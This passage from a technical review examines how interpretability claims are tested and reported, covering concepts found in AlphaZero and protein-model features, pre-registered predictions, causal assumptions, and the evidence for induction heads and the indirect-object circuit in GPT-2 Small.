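$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's activations, so a high score means the concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. A grandmaster may still have thought of it.

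All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
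| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but a net gain of 11 puzzles distributed this way implies a standard error of at least 0.3. A cruder test also suggests that the evidence is limited. If studying the concepts made no difference, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

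### What the improvement shows

Schut and colleagues counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero more often on positions they had not seen. The positions selected by $v$ may share something that a strong player can pick up from a few examples. Alternatively, the players may have simply learned to look for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who look for such moves anyway.

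A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to separate these explanations. The student networks had such a comparison. They learned more from concept puzzles than from random positions, but this was true whether they were tested on the same concept or on random positions, so some of the benefit was general chess improvement.

People can also learn from a machine without anyone looking inside it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human Go players improved after seeing unconventional strategies from the program AlphaGo. The grandmasters likewise saw AlphaZero's moves but not its activations.

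The improvement is therefore weak evidence of what the network does with $v$. Like a probe, $v$ is built to separate the lines that AlphaZero chose from the ones it rejected, but AlphaZero may not use $v$ to choose between them. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues strengthened concepts inside the network to test whether it used them, but people had already labeled those concepts. For a concept that the grandmasters learned, the equivalent test would be to remove $v$ and see whether AlphaZero gives up its plan more often in that concept's puzzles than in other positions.

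### Looking for concepts that people already have

In an earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) started from human knowledge, training probes to read familiar concepts, such as king safety, from the network's activations. The conventional chess engine Stockfish contains formulas for many of these concepts, and the researchers wrote 116 more, so they had correct answers for every position. They compared the probes with ones trained on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels. Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network.

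Chess experts had, in effect, supplied the labels, which are a sound reference for whether the network contains the information but not for whether it uses it. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, for example, could be read from early layers but not from the last shared layer, and it had almost no weight in predicting how AlphaZero rated a position. The labels also limit what the probes can find. The probes' accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network, and when the researchers split the later layers' activations into factors without using labels, they could not explain most of the factors.

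Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the paper's other results. He judged that the version from 16,000 training steps had a crude understanding of piece value, that the version from 32,000 had a solid one, and that the main advance by 64,000 was in king safety. A separate analysis of how the network rated positions also found that piece value came first and king safety later. Because Kramnik had not seen that analysis, the match is more informative than his approval of it would have been. However, his comments were too imprecise to score, and they describe how AlphaZero played, which several internal mechanisms could produce.

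### Protein features without a label

Biologists are in a similar position with protein language models, which are trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Many hope to learn new biology from these models. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe this aim as studying the model to study the biology.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of a small protein model called ESM-2 and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They scored each match with

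$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. One feature was active on two amino acids in every example of a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the score to 1. This is reasonable for features that are more specific than the database, but it makes a match easier to get.

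By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept with an $F_1$ above 0.5, compared with at most 46 single neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched a biological concept, although hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. The random language models described earlier had similar features, each tied to one token.

Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the features across layers. An unlabeled feature may respond to a pattern that biologists have not discovered, one they know but have not entered in the database, or nothing biologically meaningful. The databases have large gaps. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main collection of short functional patterns in the proteins of animals, plants and other eukaryotes had only about 350 entries in 2025. In InterPLM, one group of features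 without Swiss-Prot labels responds to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes.

*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) used more than 20 sources of annotations and also checked whether the regions that activate a feature have similar three-dimensional shapes. It found at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a database that classifies protein structures. Of 10,240 features, 615 activated on consistently similar shapes in proteins that nobody had annotated. This similarity is better evidence of a real pattern than a persuasive description, because it can be checked without relying on the description.

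Descriptions are now easy to produce. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for a larger protein model. Because every feature got a description, having one doesn't show that a feature is meaningful.

### Evidence about proteins and evidence about the model

A feature can lead to a real discovery about proteins even if the model never uses it, and a model may rely on a feature that reflects a quirk of its training data.

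| Finding | What it supports about proteins | What it supports about the model |
|---|---|---|
| A feature matches a known label | Nothing new | The information is present |
| A feature picks out similar shapes in unannotated proteins | The proteins may share a function | The information is present |
| Changing the amino acids that activate a feature alters the protein in the laboratory | Those amino acids matter | Nothing about use |
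| Removing a feature changes the model's prediction | Nothing | The model's output depends on the feature |

*From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, makes the same distinction for attention. In one protein model, up to 63% of the strongest attention links connected amino acids close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review warns that this doesn't prove the model uses this structure to make its predictions.

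Laboratory tests of unfamiliar features are hard to find, but *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes some features that could be tested. It studies a model that predicts the temperature at which nanobodies, small antibody fragments, unfold. Some features associated with high temperatures were active on amino acids already known to stabilize nanobodies, and others on "previously uncharacterized candidate stabilizing residues". A laboratory could help show whether one of these candidates stabilizes a nanobody by replacing it and measuring whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature. To learn whether the model uses the feature, researchers would still have to remove the feature from the model and see whether the predicted temperature falls.

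*RumiFold* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence for a language model that folds proteins and answers questions about their function. The researchers used annotations to label 13.7% of the autoencoder's features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. They also replaced the model's internal record of each protein with the autoencoder's reconstruction. On 300 proteins, the $F_1$ of the model's answers fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. The features *together* therefore preserve nearly everything the answers depend on, but this test can't show that any particular feature matters.

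### Designing inputs and naming confounders

Experts can do more for such tests by designing them than by judging the results, because they know which small changes to an input matter in their subject.

In one of the grandmasters' puzzles, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn had not advanced. A chess player can therefore provide two positions that differ only in where one pawn stands but call for opposite decisions, which is what activation patching needs. If a concept is supposed to involve this weakness, its activation should differ between the two positions, and patching it from one to the other should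 affect whether the network gives up the queen.

Experts can also suggest larger changes that keep the principles of a subject but remove its familiar patterns. For example, Chess960 keeps the normal rules of movement but shuffles the pieces' starting places. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, with a rating of 2750, but drops closer to amateur level at Chess960. This drop is a reason to doubt that a feature labeled "king safety" in that network represents the general principle, and to test the feature on shuffled positions.

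A specialist is also likely to notice when a concept coincides with something simpler. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied a chess network that sometimes abandons the right answer to a puzzle for a safer move. Strengthening or weakening concepts related to safety changed this behavior. But in 98.3% of these puzzles the right move was a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a "safety" concept might merely mark such moves.

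To test this rival explanation, the researchers measured how strongly each of 31 concepts encoded the type of move. They used the 27 concepts unrelated to safety to predict how large a concept's effect would be if it depended only on this encoding. Three of the four safety concepts had clearly larger effects than predicted, so move types alone do not explain them. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, had an effect only slightly larger than predicted. Someone who did not know chess might never have thought to test whether move types explained the effects.

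The same approach works for proteins. Suppose a feature is active on zinc fingers, small structures in which four amino acids, often two cysteines and two histidines, hold a zinc atom. A biologist could point out that the feature might respond only to cysteine, like some features in InterPLM's shuffled model, and test this by moving one cysteine to a place where it can't reach the zinc. This leaves the protein's composition unchanged. Moving the cysteine by one position might not be enough, because the spacing between the four amino acids can vary. If the feature stays equally active after the move breaks the site, "zinc finger" is the wrong description.

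The feature might instead respond to a family of proteins that happen to contain zinc fingers. Testing it on unrelated proteins with zinc fingers would distinguish the two explanations. The biologist could also predict an intervention's effect before seeing it, and the model's output would determine whether the prediction was right. ESM-2 was trained to fill in hidden amino acids, so if it uses the feature to recognize zinc fingers, removing the feature should lower the probability it assigns to histidine at a hidden position where a histidine binds the zinc. The probability it assigns to histidines elsewhere should change much less.

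### A blinded test of a description

Researchers can also test whether a description is specific enough for an expert to use. In each of 20 trials, an expert reads a feature's description and picks which of two sets of proteins activates the feature. The proteins should be new, a coin flip should decide the order of the sets, and the expert should get no feedback until the end.

An expert who guesses has an even chance in every trial. The probability of getting at least 15 right is

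$$P(X\ge 15)=\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.021,$$

or about 2%. For 14 it would be 5.8%, so 15 is the lowest score that passes the usual 5% threshold. But 20 trials give only a rough estimate of how good the description is. A score of 15 is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. And if researchers tested 50 useless descriptions, they should expect about one to score 15 or more.

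The inactive sets determine how hard the test is. The description "something with cysteines" may be enough to pass if those sets contain random proteins, but the expert needs the more specific description if they contain proteins with as many cysteines and no zinc finger. Proteins that activate the same feature also tend to resemble one another, so an expert might pick the more uniform set without using the description. Researchers can prevent this by filling each inactive set with proteins that all activate one other feature. They can also repeat the trials with another expert who receives the wrong description. If that expert also gets 15 right, the description did not produce the first expert's score.

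Fifteen correct answers in a well-designed test are evidence that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the model uses the feature. A variant of the test can check whether it does. In each trial, researchers remove the described feature from one copy of the model and an equally active feature from another. The expert sees how each copy's predictions changed and has to say which copy lost the described feature. Fifteen correct answers out of 20 would then be evidence that the feature affects the output as its description implies.

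## How should a finding be tested and reported?

A pass mark of 15 out of 20 means little if researchers choose it after seeing the expert's answers. The same is true of the criteria for judging a whole investigation, so several groups have proposed procedures for deciding in advance what would count for or against a finding.

### A working procedure

Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head in GPT-2 Small continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mira Okafor" and later "Mira", the head looks back to the earlier name and raises the probability of "Okafor". Researchers call such a head an induction head. An investigation could go as follows:

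1. State the claim and its rivals. The claim is that the head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies whatever came after it. One rival is that the head copies from a fixed distance back. Another is that it does nothing specific, and removing it merely disturbs later layers.
2. Choose tests on which they differ. If the researcher varies the distance between the two copies of "Mira", an induction head's attention should follow the earlier copy. A fixed-distance head would keep looking the same number of tokens back.
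3. Record the predictions, including how large an effect counts as success and how many heads the researcher will test.
4. Run controls. These include null networks and randomly chosen heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, compares removing the most induction-like 2% of heads in each layer with removing equally many random heads.
5. Intervene. Removing the head should lower the probability of "Okafor" much more than it harms predictions on text without repetition. Copying in the head's output from a text about "Mira Lindqvist" should shift the prediction towards "Lindqvist".
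6. Test new inputs, and new models if the claim covers them. Repeated strings of random tokens are useful because the model can't have memorized how they continue.
7. Report what remains unresolved, including any rival that also passed.

The choice of a single head is itself a hypothesis, since a group of heads might do the copying together. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers tend to assume a behavior is organized at whatever level their method gave results, and recommend checking neighboring levels. The researcher may therefore need to return to the first step after seeing the results of the interventions.

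Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience of choosing interventions that distinguish between rival explanations. While a mouse waits to make a movement, matching regions in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, both might do so redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern recovered soon afterwards, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Either half can therefore sustain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone could not have established.

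A circuit can pass good controls without being unique. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 extracted circuits performed better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing any one of them left the model with less than 0.5% accuracy on the task. Fifteen of those circuits came from a single model.

### Predictions made before the test

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns part of this procedure into a pipeline called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and records it before generating the test data. The researcher then runs interventions of varying strength, with controls, and finally tests, without readjusting any settings, whether the claim holds under new conditions.

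Bugaud tried the pipeline on simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time while updating an internal state. The proposed mechanism involved state dimensions that do not depend on the input. On 300 newly trained networks, the blind prediction scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the cutoff recorded in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the positive cases. All 393 controlled changes to the weights disrupted the mechanism as expected, and all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale succeeded.

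Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses failed their recorded thresholds. Reporting such failures matters because a researcher who tests 15 useless hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 54% chance of seeing at least one pass.

The pipeline is designed for claims about populations of models. Researchers can train 300 small recurrent networks, but training 300 copies of a large language model to check one circuit is impractical. A researcher studying a single model can still record predictions about new inputs, though correct predictions would support a claim about that model only.

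Two other proposals deal with how much testing is enough. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a circuit's score as an average over all the inputs and interventions the claim covers, and estimates it from a random sample with a guarantee that holds no matter when the researcher stops sampling. On circuits for the Mary sentence in GPT-2 Small, this showed that the data were too weak to support some apparent differences between methods. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proposes using a pilot study to predict how much testing a claim will need, then registering the claim and its testing budget together, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. It finds that the share of claims left undecided shrinks with the square root of the budget, so halving that share takes four times the budget.

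### Reporting the question along with the answer

The reporting workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts from the idea that an explanation is a simple model that answers questions about a complicated one. A question might be "What will the network output if we remove this head?" The explanation $e$ is good if its answers are close to the network's:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

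Here $\mu$ describes which questions the researcher asks and how often, and $D$ measures the error of an answer. If $D$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, an explanation that correctly predicts the results of 90 of 100 interventions has an estimated error $L$ of 0.1. Interchange intervention accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues used to match networks to algorithms, is $1-L$ for one choice of questions.

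The workflow asks researchers to report:

- the behavior, the inputs, the questions, the kinds of explanation they allowed and the measure of error;
- the error of the best explanation they found;
- whether other explanations do equally well, and if so, the whole set;
- how much the result varies with the data, random seeds and settings;
- how it compares with null models;
- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

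The error of the best explanation shows whether the researcher was looking for the right kind of explanation. If even the best linear probe gets 30% of the questions wrong, reporting it as the best linear explanation is accurate but not very helpful.

A researcher can still choose questions that favor a preferred explanation. The workflow doesn't prevent this, but it makes the choice visible.

*Dead Salmons* argues that the extra work is manageable. Researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty, and several kinds of null model require at most one more run of the network. The paper exempts exploratory research, which is meant to generate hypotheses. This is sensible as long as researchers label the results as exploratory.

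### The assumptions behind a causal claim

An intervention supports a claim about a mechanism only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state them. For activation patching, they list three:

- The proposed circuit includes every pathway that matters.
- The patch does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
- The output measure captures the behavior in question.

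A large patching effect doesn't show that the assumption about dormant pathways holds, as Makelov and colleagues demonstrated with a small network. Lin and Liu use the term "validation metric substitution" for presenting a good score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two.

They borrow their remedy from economics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another normally explain what would have to be true for their data to show it. Their disclosure norm has five parts:

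1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

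Lin and Liu audited published papers to show that the norm is needed. Two coders found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of 30 papers, but they had only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Abstracts rarely mention a paper's sections, so this result is weak evidence about the papers themselves. A smaller audit of ten papers is more informative because it included a search of their main texts. None had a dedicated section, although six discussed some assumptions. One person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the audit can't show how common the problem is.

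The number of papers that substitute a score for assumptions is also uncertain. It was 19 of 30 under a strict rule for settling the coders' disagreements and 26 under a permissive one. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of Lin and Liu's coding seems too harsh. Wang and colleagues tested whether the Mary circuit was complete and reported large violations, yet Lin and Liu treat completeness as an unstated assumption and record no test in the paper that could have counted against its claim. The paper deserves credit for testing completeness even though it has no section called "Identification Assumptions".

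Lin and Liu acknowledge that the norm could also produce standard paragraphs that nobody reads. The requirement to say what would count against each assumption is the best protection, because it's hard to meet with text copied from another paper.

### Do the named features predict the output?

Some tests can score an explanation without needing a known correct explanation for comparison. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AXE, which applies to explanations that rank a model's input features by importance. It tests whether the top features are enough to predict the model's output.

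Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and an explanation names gender as the most important feature. AXE finds the applicants closest to this one on gender alone and predicts the decision the model made for most of them. The prediction is correct if most were rejected. The explanation method's score is the share of decisions that AXE predicts correctly using the features the method names for each applicant.

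AXE scores an explanation against the model's decisions instead of the true outcomes, so the same explanation can get different scores for two models. Comparing the explanation with the features that experts consider important would give both models the same score. AXE also uses only real data points. Methods that alter a feature and measure the change in output can create unrealistic inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this by making the model behave differently on those inputs.

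Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that based their decisions on race or gender but were designed to make LIME or SHAP identify a harmless decoy feature instead. AXE scored the true feature above the decoys for all ten. Two measures based on altering features failed to do so for three and seven of the models, respectively. For one lending model, AXE scored gender at 1.00 and the decoy at 0.68, while one of the other measures scored gender at only 0.032 and the decoy at 0.148.

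This was a favorable test, because each model's decisions depended on a single feature. AXE scores also need a baseline, since the wrong features scored between 0.53 and 0.79. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model uses the feature. If a dataset contained two identical columns and the model used only one, AXE would give both the same score. The published test covers yes-or-no decisions from tables of data, so it provides no direct evidence about circuits or activations.

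### Does the finding help with a practical task?

Researchers can also test whether a finding helps with an engineering task, such as editing or debugging a model. They should compare the results with those of a method that has the same budget but doesn't use the finding. Otherwise, they may credit the finding with an improvement that any change of that size would have produced.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, make such comparisons with CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits and uses them to modify models. The paper reports results for shrinking and retraining models, but none for editing or debugging them, although the library includes tools for editing a model's knowledge.

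In one experiment, different methods ranked the heads and perceptrons in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and the lowest-ranked 30% were removed. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Ranking method | Uses a circuit? | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on the model's error) | No | 102.7% |
| IBCircuit | Yes | 98.6% |
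| EAP-GP | Yes | 92.7% |
| EAP | Yes | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 57.1% |
| Random | No | 51.9% |
| CD-T | Yes | 50.2% |

Most circuit methods were much better than random removal, but the best method didn't use a circuit. Comparing them only with random removal would have made circuits look more valuable than they were.

In another experiment, Seth and colleagues retrained only 30% of a model's weights, chosen either from a circuit or at random. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, accuracy averaged 0.1 percentage points lower with weights from the circuit than with random ones. Restricting the training protected the model's general ability to predict text, but random selection protected it about as well. Without the random control, the circuit would have appeared to be responsible for that protection.

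Circuits also guided a third modification, storing some components less precisely to save memory. A circuit's patching score, which measures how well it reproduces the model's output under patching, did not significantly predict how much accuracy the model kept. The equivalent score under ablation did, with a correlation of 0.73 across nine methods. When components were removed instead, the patching score had a correlation of −0.78 with the accuracy kept, so circuits that scored higher tended to be worse guides to what could be removed. That figure comes from one model, one task and one random seed, so it may not generalize.

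Usefulness therefore doesn't establish a mechanism. The Taylor method gave the best results, but it doesn't explain how the model answers questions. In the OR network, switching on $h_1$ reliably produces the output, but $h_1$ isn't the whole mechanism. And a correct account of a mechanism may not help an engineer whose task depends on something else. A practical improvement is good evidence that a method works for that purpose if it is measured against a suitable baseline and reported with an estimate of uncertainty.

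### Five verdict tiers

The Mechanistic Validity project proposes combining all the evidence for a claim into a verdict. Its page *Verdicts* defines five tiers, each of which includes the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Main additional evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A precise claim, a measurement and a prediction that could fail |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behavior more than disrupting equally many random components |
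| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behavior, affects other behaviors much less, and gives consistent results |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the claim holds for new prompts or model sizes |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | Every component's function is known, a new quantitative prediction succeeded, and researchers have tested where the claim stops being true |

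The weakest kind of evidence determines the tier, so a clever intervention can't make up for an unreliable measurement. A claim falls outside the tiers if the evidence contradicts it ("disconfirmed") or if rival accounts explain the evidence equally well ("underdetermined"). The example of an underdetermined claim concerns a circuit that completes descriptions of computer functions. The circuit may keep track of which variable is which or copy from a fixed position, and nobody had tested it on prompts where these two mechanisms would produce different outputs.

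The tiers are one group's proposal, modeled partly on systems for grading medical evidence. *Verdicts* reports no test of whether claims in higher tiers hold up better, and it places induction heads in both tier 3 and tier 4.

### Induction heads

It helps to separate two claims about induction heads. The narrow one is that certain heads continue repeated sequences by finding an earlier match and copying what followed. The broad one is that they produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions.

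Several kinds of evidence support the narrow claim. In the usual account, a head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came before it. At the second "Mira", the induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mira", which is "Okafor", and copies it. Researchers can see where the head attends, and they can check whether the weights of the two heads fit together as the account requires. Ablating the heads tests whether the copying depends on them.

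In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) add evidence from the weights and from training. They found a simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head. For a simplified transformer and task, they proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and their experiments showed that three of these account for the head's emergence. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the text's length, so it takes about four times as long when the text is twice as long.

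These methods have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to place the narrow claim in tier 4, at least for small models. The details may still need correction. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an account by replacing activations that should make no difference if the account is right. Applying this test to a small language model led to a refined account of how that model continues repeated sequences.

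The project's own case for tier 4 is harder to check. *Verdict Tier 4* names two heads in GPT-2 Small and reports a Jaccard index of 0.72 between the heads people identified by hand and those ACDC found, but gives no source for that figure. It lists the functions of all the supporting heads and a new quantitative prediction as still missing. Muşat and colleagues' result partly supplies the prediction, though it concerns how long the heads take to form, not what they do once formed.

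The evidence for the broad claim is weaker. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022), which proposed it, followed 34 transformers through training and reported more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads appeared at the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, but something else that formed then could have caused the improvement. The paper describes its own evidence for the broad claim as preliminary and indirect.

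Later work points to another kind of head, the function-vector head, which carries a compact representation of the task a prompt demonstrates, such as translating words into French. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the two kinds on 19 language tasks. Many heads have some of both properties, so when testing one kind, the researchers left out heads that ranked in the top 2% for the other. They concluded that function-vector heads drive the ability to learn a task from a few examples.

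Which heads seem to matter more for in-context learning also depends on how researchers measure it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared three models, and in all of them, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. When the models predicted ordinary text, removing induction heads had a larger effect as the text got longer. That effect eventually exceeded the effect of removing function-vector heads in the model that gained layers during training and the model that reused its layers, but not in the standard model.

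Induction heads may also depend on other heads for more complex patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing heads that match the current context with earlier ones made the induction heads worse at attending to the right places. It also harmed the model's predictions much more than removing random heads did. A single verdict on "induction heads" would hide the difference between a well-supported claim about copying and a disputed claim about learning.

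### The circuit for the Mary sentence

*Verdicts* places the published circuit for indirect objects in tier 2, and *Case Study* describes it as approaching tier 3. The evidence from the weights and the coherent account of the heads' roles count in its favor. The main thing missing is a test on other tasks.

The original experiments weaken some of the audit's reasoning. *Case Study* reports that removing the circuit lowers the logit gap by 87%, but 87% is the share that remained when Wang and colleagues averaged out the other heads. The audit also reports that removing one name mover lowers the gap by about 1.2, whereas Gong and colleagues changed it by only 0.28 when they removed all three. The evidence that individual heads are necessary is therefore weaker than the audit implies. *Case Study* also says that Méloux and colleagues found equally good rival circuits for this task, but the networks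 they searched exhaustively were much smaller.

The audit's other criticisms are valid. It cites later work in which the 87% fell below 50% when researchers replaced the averages with values from other inputs. It also found no confidence interval for the 87%. Under the weakest-link rule, an unreliable measurement would keep the claim in tier 1, and the project doesn't explain why one whose reliability is unreported should be treated more leniently.

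*Verdict Tier 4* gives a higher verdict to a "robust core", the heads on which Wang and colleagues' analysis, ACDC and EAP-IG all agree. The size of that core depends on how researchers run the methods. In Seth and colleagues' comparison, EAP-IG's top 15 components included nine of the 15 published heads they were looking for, but ACDC's included only two, so at most two heads could belong to the core. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor result to forcing its circuit to a fixed size.

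In the same comparison, CD-T, a method that tracks how each component's signal passes through the network, produced a possible alternative to the published account. It reproduced the model's behavior well, scoring 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under ablation, but none of the published heads was among its top 15 components, 12 of which were multilayer perceptrons. This doesn't refute the published account, because the published heads may appear further down the ranking, but it suggests that the perceptrons, whose contribution Wang and colleagues left unexplained, deserve further study.

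Tier 2 is a reasonable verdict for the circuit if the report limits the claim to GPT-2 Small and sentences built from similar templates. The most useful next experiment would be to remove the 26 heads and, separately, random sets of 26 heads, then compare how much each removal harms the model's ability to identify indirect objects and to do other tasks, such as matching verbs to their subjects.
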